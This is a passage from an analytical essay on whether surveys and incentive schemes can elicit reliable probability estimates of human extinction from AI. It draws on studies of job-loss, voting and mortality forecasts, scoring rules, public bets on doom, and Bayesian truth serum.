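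Workers can predict job loss to some extent. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that workers' stated chances of losing a job predicted later job losses even after he accounted for the usual demographic predictors. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019), in *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, matched survey answers to administrative records and found that workers predicted job loss quite well. Average answers are less consistently accurate. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, the average stated chance of job loss was close to the actual rate in 1994. But Australian workers typically overpredict job loss, especially in downturns, according to *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021).

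Lay probabilities matched outcomes most impressively for voting. For *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, Delavande and Manski (2010) asked members of a US internet panel for the percent chance that they would vote. Among 1,474 people who answered in the second half of September and reported back in November, the average answer was 90%, and 90% said they had voted. The averages were also close to reported turnout within smaller groups. People who said in words that they would "probably" vote gave an average of 73%, and 75% of them reported voting. Those who said they would "probably not" vote gave an average of 23%, and 23% reported voting.

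Some respondents may have claimed to vote when they hadn't. In an older election survey, reported turnout was 8 to 14 points higher than official records showed. The panel was also unusual, since national turnout was only about 62%. And a person who says she is 90% likely to vote can make herself right by voting. The voting study is strong evidence that people can express an intention as a percentage, but little evidence that they can forecast events they don't control.

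### Where the averages go wrong

The next table compares average answers with actual rates. The two actual survival rates come from life tables, and the actual voting rate comes from respondents' reports. The figures for insurance, jobs and burglary come from the Survey of Economic Expectations. Its 1994 sample of 1,036 people in the labor force answered questions about the year ahead, and a new sample of 1,024 reported in 1995 what had happened.

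| Event | Average answer | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in 2008 | 90% | 90% |
| Living to 75 | 65% | 68% |
| Living to 85 | 43% | 35% |
| Losing a job within a year | Men 15%, women 21% | Men 18%, women 18% |
| Having no health insurance in a year's time | Men 15%, women 16% | Men 15%, women 13% |
| Burglary within a year | Men 16%, women 17% | Men 5%, women 3% |
| Death before age 20 (asked at 15 or 16) | 20% | 0.4% |

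The two large errors are for the two rarest events. Crime also gets a lot of news coverage, which people may have relied on to judge burglary. Most of what the public knows about AI and extinction also comes from news coverage.

The estimates of early death come from the 1997 National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which about 3,500 Americans aged 15 and 16 estimated the chances of various events in their lives. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, two of the psychologists who planned the questions with Manski, describe the results in *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations* (2017). On average, the teenagers gave themselves an 18% chance of dying within a year, when the actual risk was below 0.1%, and a 20% chance of dying before they turned 20.

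*Can Adolescents Predict Significant Life Events?* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) found that teenagers' probability answers about many events correlated with what later happened. Their average answers were accurate or somewhat optimistic, except for dying. The averages for getting a high-school diploma and for being arrested were close to the actual rates, so these teenagers could use percentages.

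Persoskie (2013), in *How well can adolescents really judge risk?*, used the same survey to show that this success was modest. He took pairs of girls in which one became pregnant within a year and the other did not. The girls' own estimates correctly identified which one became pregnant 65% of the time, while a simple tally of risk factors, such as having had sex before, did so 87% of the time. Adding the girls' estimates to the tally made no difference. Of the girls who became pregnant, 53% had put their chance at zero.

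That last figure doesn't mean that most zeros were badly wrong. If 5 girls in 100 became pregnant and 75 in 100 had said zero, for example, then fewer than 4% of those who said zero became pregnant, which is still above the 0% they gave. Likewise, some people who answer 0% for extinction might accept a chance of several percent if they thought about it for longer.

### Why teenagers expected to die

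Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff found one explanation by having young people think aloud as they answered. Some said "fifty-fifty" when they meant that they didn't know, a familiar habit on percentage scales. This habit distorts the average far more when an event is rare. Suppose a third of people answer 50% for this reason and everyone else knows the true rate. The group's average estimate of the chance of living to 75 would be 62% instead of 68%, while its average for dying before 20 would be 17% instead of 0.4%.

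Uncertain answers of 50% can't be the whole explanation. For them alone to produce an average of 20%, 40% of the teenagers would have had to say 50%. If everyone else had given the true rate of 0.4%, the median would also have been 0.4%. The actual median was about 10%, some 25 times the true rate.

Follow-up experiments showed that fewer people say 50% when they mark their answer on a line, or when they are asked what percentage of people will experience something rather than how likely one person is to experience it. A survey about extinction could use the line. Because there is only one humanity, the survey could ask the percentage question only by having respondents imagine a hundred worlds like ours.

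The numbers may also express a real sense of danger. Teenagers who gave higher chances of dying were more worried about their health and safety and took more risks, both at the time and as young adults. *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors* (Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues, 2012) found a similar link in a survey that asked adolescents about living to 35. But according to Mind Hacks' *Teenagers* (2010), teenagers' estimates of their chances of dying were strongly related to how much crime they expected to suffer and only weakly, if at all, to the violence or ill health they had already experienced. This pattern fits general pessimism better than a reaction to bad experiences.

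Teenagers overestimate their chances of dying even when they answer in words, so the percentage scale is not the only cause. In a Gallup survey, 48% said they were "somewhat likely" to die in a car accident before reaching adulthood. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff describe a survey of 3,000 adults in Malawi who also greatly overestimated their chances of dying, although their answers about HIV mostly obeyed the rules of probability and agreed with their reported behavior.

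The teenagers' answers also barely changed with the time period. They gave 18% for one year and 20% for four, though a steady risk of 18% a year would add up to about 55% over four years. Each teenager answered both questions, yet about a third of those who gave different numbers gave the lower one for the longer period. They may have been expressing a feeling as a number, or making a sincere estimate that neglected time.

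The teenagers' estimates of the chance of dying were not random, since they correlated with later risky behavior, but they were useless as death rates. They implied that a fifth of American teenagers would die, which was too high by a factor of 50. Critics used the result to attack percentage questions in general, and the survey dropped all of them for several rounds. It later brought them back, except for the questions about dying.

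### Whether people act on their answers

Beliefs should guide choices as well as predict events, and several studies have found that stated probabilities correlate with behavior. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff report that people in the Health and Retirement Study who thought they would die sooner were more likely to retire and claim their state pension early. In a Dutch survey, people who gave higher chances of a rising stock market were more likely to own shares. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop found that workers who thought they might lose their jobs bought cheaper cars and fewer new ones.

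Artay (2023), in *Predictive Validity of Subjective Survival Probabilities*, again found that people's survival answers predict their deaths, and examined what this means for annuity markets. An annuity pays its owner an income until death, so it is a better deal for someone who expects to live to 95 than for someone who expects to die at 70. If buyers know something about their own lifespans that insurers don't, annuities will attract the people who cost insurers the most.

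Spending is harder to explain. A worker who is nearly sure she will lose her job should cut back beforehand, so her spending should fall less when she loses it. Stephens found little evidence of this, since households' spending fell about as much after a job loss whether or not they had expected it. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending*, which found that spending in Australia fell by about 9% at unemployment, also reports a result contrary to the standard prediction. Weissler (2023), in *Job loss expectations*, calls the evidence on unexpected job loss mixed and cites other work in which spending did fall before predictable losses.

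These workers may not have believed their answers enough to act on them. But some may have had no spending left to cut, and random error in their answers would also make the measured difference smaller. Job loss is familiar, can happen within months, and is easier to cope with for people who have saved. If people's estimates of it predict so little about their spending, extinction estimates will probably predict little about pension contributions, even among people who mean what they say.

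### What carries over to extinction

Manski concludes that percentage answers mostly make sense when questions concern "well-defined events that are relevant to respondents' lives". Extinction would certainly be relevant, but it is less clear that it shares the other features that make people's answers about health and jobs useful.

Much of the predictive power in these studies comes from private information. For example, a worker knows that her boss has stopped inviting her to meetings, and a smoker knows that he has a cough. Few people have private information about the risk of extinction, apart from some employees of AI companies. Extinction also happens to everyone or to no one, so answers about it can't have predictive validity in the sense of being higher among the people who go on to experience the event.

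People's wishes can also influence their estimates more when the event is a shared one. The internet panel that used percentages accurately to predict its own turnout disagreed about who would win. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012) reports that committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percentage points on each candidate's chances. They may have been hopeful, or may have assumed that most other people thought as they did.

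Answers about public events can also be unsteady. The Michigan Survey of Consumers asked Americans for the chance that a stock-fund investment would gain value, and interviewed many of them again six months later. According to Manski, the second answer was on average

$$24.14 + 0.43 \times \text{first answer}$$

People who first said 80% would average about 59% the next time they were asked, and people who first said 20% would average about 33%. News about the market may explain part of the change. Very high answers about extinction may also fall when people are asked again.

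People also can't use personal experience or feedback to correct their estimates of the probability of extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the outcome. They can learn about ageing and job loss from what happens to their parents and colleagues. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff mention a study in which teenagers who started driving or drinking lowered their high estimates of the dangers, presumably because most trips and parties ended safely.

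The true chance of extinction is disputed, and it determines how much the habits that distorted the teenagers' average would distort the public's. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 20%, the distortion would be only moderate. If it is one in a thousand, a few people who say 50% to mean "no idea" could account for nearly all of a sample's mean. Dividing the public's answers by 50 would still be a mistake, because the teenagers' average was too high by a factor of about four on one survey question and fifty on another.

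Finally, being wrong about extinction has almost no consequences for the respondent. Someone who underestimates her chance of losing her job may run out of money, but an office worker who thinks the chance of extinction is 30% lives much as she would if she thought it was 1%. High stakes alone don't make answers accurate, since teenagers were most wrong about their chance of dying young, which matters enormously to them.

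The definition of the event is one of the few of these features that researchers can improve. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff found that when economists asked Americans about "prices in general", many thought of gas or food, whose prices had risen faster than the rest. Respondents were more likely to think of the whole economy when asked about "inflation", a word that survey designers had avoided as too difficult. Similar interviews could show whether people who hear "human extinction" think of the death of every person or of a disaster that kills most of them.

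Manski also suggests letting people answer with a range. A later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, covers work by researchers who question whether people hold well-defined probabilities. Someone who gives 10–15% for losing her job and 0–50% for extinction shows that only the first is a firm estimate, which single numbers would have hidden.

### Near-term questions about AI

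Researchers could test the public on AI questions that resolve within a year or two. Some could be personal, such as how likely the respondent is to lose her job because her employer has started using AI. People would probably answer these about as well as they answer other questions about their jobs, so researchers would learn little about their answers on extinction.

Questions about public events would come closer to the extinction question. For example, researchers could ask whether Congress will pass a particular AI law, or whether an AI system will cause a power cut that affects a million people. Everyone shares the outcome, so each question gives only one result however many people answer it, and researchers would need many questions. If the public gives an average of 20% to each of 50 unrelated events, about ten should happen if those answers are accurate. If only one does, the public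 overestimates such events much as it overestimated burglary.

Researchers could also ask the same people to estimate the chance of extinction. If those who say 60% for extinction are also the ones who give 40% to AI accidents that almost never happen, their extinction answers probably come largely from pessimism or a habit of using high numbers. If they judge the accidents as well as everyone else does, that explanation is weaker, though they could still be expressing a feeling about extinction in particular.

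Such a test could expose probabilities that are far too high, but it would do little to check low ones. If people gave each of the 50 events a 1% chance and none happened, that would not show they were wrong, because it would happen about 60% of the time even if 1% were right. The test also could not distinguish 1% from 1 in 15 million, the difference that matters most for the typical answer about extinction.

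## Why extinction forecasts cannot be scored or easily bet on

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, researchers can pay people according to how accurate they were. They usually use a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they really believe. If such a rule worked for extinction, it would remove the reward for exaggerating.

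### How a proper scoring rule works

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$(f - x)^2$$

Here *f* is the forecast, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Honesty is the best policy under this rule. If a person believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*, she expects a penalty of

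$$p(1 - f)^2 + (1 - p)f^2 = (f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

Her report can't change the last term. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If she believes a flood has a 15% chance and says 80%, she adds 0.65², or about 0.42, to her expected penalty.

Now suppose a researcher offers $100 minus $100 times the penalty for a forecast of extinction. The respondent can collect only if humanity survives, so she expects to receive

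$$(1 - p) \times \$100\,(1 - f^2)$$

This is largest when *f* is zero, whatever she believes (unless she is certain of extinction, in which case she expects nothing whatever she says). Someone who believes the chance is 60% would get $64 if she said so and humanity survived, but $100 if she had said 0%. Someone who believes it is 1% would also earn most by saying 0%. Other proper scoring rules fail in the same way, because when an event doesn't happen, they all pay most to people who gave it a probability of 0%.

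Extinction is an extreme case of a more general problem. As *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* points out, the usual payment schemes assume that money is worth the same to people whatever happens. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, draw on an older proof that a proper rule stops being proper if one outcome counts for more than another. If a dollar is worth *w* times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, the best report under the Brier score is

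$$f = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

This equals *p* when *w* is 1 and zero when *w* is 0. In a disaster that left survivors but wrecked the economy, a dollar might be worth a tenth as much as before. Someone who thought such a disaster 50% likely should then report about 9%.

A researcher could try to fix this by paying respondents in advance. On the same $100 scale, a respondent who says 80% would get $96 today and owe $60 if humanity survives. One who says 10% would get $19 today and another $80 if humanity survives. These amounts reproduce the Brier score for both outcomes, so respondents again do best by answering honestly, if they value money today and money in 2100 equally and someone can collect the debt.

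### Long waits and single cases

The long wait is a separate problem, which also affects forecasts that people will be around to check. A promise of $100 at the end of 2100 is worth about $11 today to someone who discounts the future by 3% a year, and less than $3 at 5%. That gives people little reason to think hard about their answers, and most of today's adults will be dead by then. The delay doesn't favor a high or a low answer if the money arrives on the same date whatever happens.

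Delay biases answers when forecasters are rewarded as soon as the event happens. Hoga and Lehmann studied 202 people on Metaculus, a website where forecasters earn points for accuracy. Some questions had a fixed date, such as who would control the US Senate after an election, while others could be settled early, such as whether Ukraine would cut Russia's land route to Crimea before 2024. Impatient forecasters gain by overstating the chance of an event that could happen early, because they can be proved right quickly but wrong only at the deadline. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was about 33% when the date was fixed and 36% when the event could come early. Hoga and Lehmann can't fully rule out some other bias about open-ended events. If impatience is the cause, it should inflate forecasts of AI disasters that people survive, whereas the lack of any reward after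 extinction pushes forecasts of extinction toward zero.

Extinction also offers no repeated cases from which to judge calibration. Each election is unique too, but researchers can judge a forecaster's calibration across many elections. Survival to 2101 is only about 1.2 times as likely under a 1% forecast of extinction as under a 20% forecast (99% against 80%). If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 1% will have the better score, but the result will be weak evidence that she was closer to the truth.

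People may also be less careful when nobody can check their forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI in the 2022 tournament gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. But someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive only in the 2040s should show the same pattern, giving low probabilities for the 2020s and high ones for the whole century.

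### Bets that pay the pessimist first

Some people have bet on the end of the world by having the optimist pay in advance. The best-known example is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth by then.

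The pessimist in this bet has $100 to spend now and may have to repay $200 in 13 years. If *p* is her probability of extinction before then and *r* is her yearly discount rate after inflation, leaving aside the risk of extinction itself, she breaks even when

$$100 = \frac{(1 - p) \times 200}{(1 + r)^{13}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{(1 + r)^{13}}{2}$$

She should accept if her probability is higher than this. Whether she should accept depends heavily on her patience, as the table shows for two people from Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15% and 80%. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, their answers imply a chance of about 3% and 24% over 13 years.

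| Discount rate | Break-even probability | Respondent who said 15% | Respondent who said 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Should refuse | Should refuse |
| 3% | 27% | Should refuse | Should refuse |
| 5% | 6% | Should refuse | Should accept |
| 6% | None needed | Should accept | Should accept |

The bet separates these two people only at 5%. At about 5.5% interest, $100 doubles in 13 years anyway, so Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

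Two people can make this bet even if they agree on the chance of extinction. If both put it at 10%, an impatient person who discounts at 5% gains by taking the $100, and a more patient person who discounts at 3% gains by lending it.

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. At a discount rate of 3%, an optimist who is sure of repayment should offer the bet if he puts the chance of extinction below 27%. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimist will default for some ordinary reason, that limit falls to about 8%. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity. Another reader thought Yudkowsky's creditworthiness might depend on his views about AI.

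Yudkowsky warned that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a firm view about the odds. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He wrote that he had wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival.

Shorter bets depend less on patience. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan describes paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500 plus inflation on January 1, 2030. The break-even probability of extinction over those four years is 50% with no discounting and still 39% at a discount rate of 5%. But someone who can borrow only at credit-card rates might accept the bet without expecting extinction at all, because a debt at 19% interest doubles in four years.

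Colbourn had made a larger bet in 2024, and he had several motives for it. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, explains that he gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. In return, Colbourn will owe €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are still alive. Colbourn put the chance of doom at around 60%, but said his main motive was to signal his concern. He also thought money would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than in 2028, and he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income.

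Grilo's side of the bet was no more precise as a measure of belief. He calculated that the bet was worth making if he had at least a 60% chance of getting the money back. Someone who trusted Colbourn completely and put the chance of extinction at 30% could therefore have made the same bet as Grilo, whose own estimate was about one in ten million a year.

Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% also sees a 50% chance of having to live with the debt. Borrowing also helps her only if she spends the money before the end. If she sets aside enough to repay the loan, she gains nothing from it, and if she doesn't, lenders have good reason to refuse her. Whether someone makes such a bet therefore depends on her patience, her access to credit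 and the other side's trust at least as much as on her beliefs.

### When explaining the payment changes the answer

Payments can also distort answers to questions with known outcomes. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told undergraduates the chance (8 in 10, for example) that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report it. The students could win $8, and under the payment rule they were most likely to win if they reported the number they had just read.

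All the students learned that honesty maximized their chances of winning. One group also saw how each answer would affect those chances, and 41.5% of its reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see this. When the true probability was not 50%, the error rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Many of the extra errors were toward 50%.

The payment table helps explain this. A student who correctly says 80% has a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red, but only 36% if it is blue. If she says 70% instead, her chance is 91% with the red urn and 51% with the blue. Her overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%, so she gives up little to protect herself against the unlikely outcome. Some students said afterward that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up.

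Results differ online, where attention varies more. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* found no difference in average accuracy between people paid a flat fee and those whose pay depended on their answers. The flat-fee group gave the most answers of exactly 50%, and less-educated people were more accurate with the complex payments. Perhaps students who study a payment table choose 50% for safety, while online respondents with nothing at stake choose it to save effort. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that payment schemes designed to reward honesty took more mental effort than simply asking.

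These findings suggest that researchers do best to tell people they will earn more by answering honestly, without explaining the arithmetic, but researchers couldn't truthfully say this about extinction forecasts.

The Brier score also penalizes misreported small probabilities very little. With an $8 prize, a student who believes a probability is 1% but reports 11% loses 8 cents on average. The college graduates' two medians for extinction were 5% and 1 in 15 million, and someone who believed one but reported the other would lose about 2 cents on average.

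Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring, in which the penalty is

$$-\ln(\text{the probability given to what happened})$$

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If an event happens, the penalty is about 3 for someone who gave it 5%, about 16.5 for someone who gave it 1 in 15 million, and infinite for someone who called it impossible. The heavy penalty for giving too low a number applies only if the event happens, and after extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

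### Scoring nearer events

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose scoring forecasts of early-warning signs and having forecasters predict one another's answers. A good set of signs should be closely related to the long-run danger but not to one another, so that each adds new information. The researchers acknowledge that the questions that resolve soonest often have the least certain connection to extinction.

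The difficulty is clear when we write a person's probability of extinction in terms of a nearer event *E*, such as a serious AI accident by 2030:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(E)\,P(\text{extinction if } E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(\text{extinction if not } E)$$

Researchers can score only *P(E)*. Suppose two people both give the accident a 30% chance. One puts the chance of extinction at 50% if the accident happens and 10% if it doesn't, which makes 22% overall. The other says 2% and 0.1%, which makes about 0.7%. They get the same score, though one thinks extinction is more than thirty times as likely as the other does. Scores on near events are therefore evidence about the quality of extinction forecasts only if we assume that people who are good at predicting accidents are also good at judging what accidents lead to.

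Both sides can collect on a bet about a near-term event, but such a bet doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. Ignoring the wait for payment, the first side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%. Someone could take that side because they expect explosive growth, while also thinking it will be perfectly safe.

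The first results from the 2022 tournament give little evidence that accuracy carries over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved, out of 172, and their estimates of the long-run risks. The educated public was much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the participants' median, at about the 3rd percentile. But since accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about extinction, researchers can't tell from this whether the public's 5% was too high or too low.

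The experts foresaw AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but that may not make their higher estimates of AI risk more reliable. Across four measures, such as an AI winning gold in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. However, the experts were further off about green technology. Their median forecast for carbon captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with 0.32 million from the superforecasters, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may simply have expected faster progress in every field, which would explain both results.

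### Scoring old long-range forecasts

Researchers can avoid a long wait by scoring forecasts collected decades ago. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions for up to 25 years ahead, made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group also judged which borders would change. All the forecasters were experts or well-informed generalists, so the results provide little direct evidence about the public.

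Specialists were more accurate than the others on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057, and they also beat a formula that used the actual rate of change. They did no better than the others on borders (0.097 against 0.092). Some people can therefore make skilled forecasts 25 years ahead on some subjects, but being an expert is not enough. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance.

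The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat, which is the closest these forecasts come to extinction:

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear weapons specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. But the two groups nearly agree about 2047 and 2097, so knowing which group was more accurate doesn't help narrow the estimates for those years.

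A single event could also have reversed the ranking. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average penalty would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others. Researchers who apply such records to extinction have to assume that the quiet decades they scored were representative of the risk, and that skill at judging which of twenty countries will build a bomb extends to an event that has never happened.

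## Scoring answers by how surprisingly common they are

Researchers can pay people for an extinction forecast as soon as a survey ends if they score each answer against other people's answers instead of the outcome. These methods are called *peer prediction*. Lehmann (2025) reviews more than 25 of them in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and counts global catastrophes among the problems they might help with.

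The simplest method pays people whose answers match, but it discourages unusual answers. Lehmann describes an online game in which two players label the same picture and earn points if their labels match. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Someone who thinks extinction is likely but expects most people to disagree would also earn more by hiding her view.

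A more complex method from 2005 avoids this, but the researcher has to know beforehand how people's views affect what they expect of others. In 2014 researchers tested a simple version in which players could see what each combination of reports would earn. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and they were less truthful than people who got a flat fee.

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed *Bayesian truth serum*, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. The survey asks respondents for these predictions.

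### How the score works

Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and then predicts what share of people will choose each option. Suppose respondents are asked "Is the chance of human extinction by 2100 at least 10%?" and 40% say yes. Each of them predicts that 42% will say yes, and each person who says no predicts 24%.

The researcher combines the predictions with a *geometric mean*, which means averaging their logarithms and converting the result back. This gives 30% for yes and 68% for no. (Geometric means don't have to add up to 100%.) The *information score* of an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by this mean:

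$$\text{yes: } \ln\frac{0.40}{0.30} \approx +0.29 \qquad\qquad \text{no: } \ln\frac{0.60}{0.68} \approx -0.13$$

"Yes" gets the higher score, even though most people said no, because respondents underestimated how many of them would say yes. The higher score doesn't mean that the chance of extinction is at least 10%.

A second part, the *prediction score*, rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The full score of person *i*, who chose option *j*, is

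$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_j}{\bar{y}_j} + \alpha \sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{p_{ik}}{\bar{x}_k}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who chose option *k*, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the predictions for it, and $p_{ik}$ is person *i*'s own prediction. The weight α can be any positive number. The prediction score is a proper scoring rule that is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. If α is 1, people who said yes lose almost nothing on their predictions and total about +0.29, while people who said no lose 0.06 and total about −0.19. The scores of everyone in the survey then add up to zero.

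If one person predicts 0% for an option, the geometric mean of the predictions for that option is zero, and anyone who chose it gets an infinite score. Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* prevented this by requiring a prediction of at least 1% for every option.

The method also needs a fixed set of options, which is awkward for percentages. Researchers could offer ranges, such as "below 1%" and "1% to 10%", but the choice of ranges could influence people's answers. A related method allows only yes-or-no questions. Lehmann considers using it to ask whether the chance of a major AI crisis this century is at least *x*%, for 100 different values of *x*, but concludes that this would be impractical and exhausting.

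### Why honesty should pay

A person's own view is evidence about how common that view is. In the invented survey, people who think the chance is at least 10% expect more agreement with that view than other people do. If respondents also know how the other side predicts, they should expect these scores:

| Respondent's view | Share she expects to say yes | Average prediction she expects | Expected score for yes | Expected score for no |
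|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 42% | 30% | +0.32 | −0.16 |
| Below 10% | 24% | 27% | −0.13 | +0.06 |

The first person thinks 42% is the best prediction. She knows that people who disagree with her will predict less, so she expects the average prediction to be too low and yes to be surprisingly common. The second person reasons the same way about no. Each should expect to earn most by answering honestly, although only the first turns out to be right. (The table simplifies by treating each person's prediction as certain.)

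Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody expects to gain by changing her own answer if everyone else is honest. This holds even for people who think they are in the minority, like the first person, who still does best by saying yes.

Psychologists have often found that people treat their own views as a guide to other people's. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes a classic experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing than students who were not. Psychologists first called this a bias, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be a reasonable inference from a sample of one.

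But the reward for honesty can be small. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid $1.50 per point of the information score. At that rate, the second person in the table would lose about 30 cents on average by saying yes. If she wants governments to regulate AI companies, she might accept that loss to make the public look more alarmed.

### Whether the assumptions fit extinction

The proof that honest answers score best assumes enough respondents that no one person's answer noticeably changes the share giving each answer. National surveys easily meet this condition, but the other assumptions are harder to meet on a subject most people have rarely thought about.

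One assumption behind this scoring method is a *common prior*, meaning that everyone would have the same expectations about other people's answers if they set their own views aside. People who give the same answer should then make identical predictions about how others will answer. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice. They could vary even more for extinction, since some respondents follow the debate about AI every day and others have never discussed it.

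The incentive can reverse if people's expectations differ enough. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10%, but her friends laugh at her for it, so she expects only 10% of people to say "yes". If she thinks everyone who says "no" will predict 24%, she should expect an average prediction of about 22%. She would then expect "yes" to be surprisingly rare, and to earn more by saying "no". Such people may exist, since Rethink Priorities suggested that some British adults might not have named AI as a cause of extinction for fear of sounding silly.

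Respondents must also be able to infer something about other people's answers from their own. They can do this even with a constructed answer. A respondent who says yes because she remembers a film about killer robots can reasonably guess that other people remember it too. But someone with no opinion who answers at random learns nothing about anyone else from her answer. She has no reason to expect either answer to be surprisingly common, so the payment gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

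Finally, respondents have to expect one another to answer honestly. Suppose everyone who dislikes AI companies says yes, whatever they think of the odds, and everyone knows this. A respondent's own dislike of the companies is then evidence about how many people will say yes. If she dislikes them but puts the chance at 2%, she should still expect yes to be surprisingly common, so she would earn more by falsely answering yes. The payments would then encourage respondents to keep using the question to protest.

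### Promising people that honesty pays

Researchers rarely explain the formula to respondents and usually tell them that a method developed at MIT rewards truthful answers. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method* and argues that most experiments on the serum test the effect of this promise rather than the effect of the scoring. He also points out that the promise may be false, because honesty maximizes people's expected earnings only if all the assumptions hold.

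Weaver and Prelec tested the serum by asking people which names and terms they recognized from a list. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognize them was lying, careless or mistaken. In some groups, people also earned money for every item they claimed to recognize. The table shows the share of invented items that people said they recognized:

| Experiment | Without the serum | With the serum |
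|---|---|---|
| First, no payment for claims | 20% | 14% |
| First, 10 cents per claim | 42% | 14% |
| Second, no payment for claims | 24% | 13% |
| Second, 25 cents per claim | 55% | 16% |

The serum groups claimed to recognize about as many real items as the group with no special incentives, so they were not just saying no to everything. In the first experiment, which had 133 participants, the serum groups learned their scores only at the end, so seeing the scores can't have caused the improvement. The promise could have caused it, as could the chance of a $25 bonus for the top third.

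The scores from that experiment also show that whether the formula rewards honesty depends on how honest everyone else is. In the serum groups, claiming to recognize an invented item scored about −1 on average. Among people who earned 10 cents per claim and heard nothing about the serum, such false claims scored +0.23 on average, higher than the +0.08 for an honest no. They scored higher because more people in this group exaggerated than its members had predicted.

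In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked 3,854 people to toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports should average 50% tails. Tails made up 43% of reports in the ordinary group and 47% in a group told about Bayesian truth serum. Higher ordinary pay did not make people more honest in separate tests, so the extra money alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

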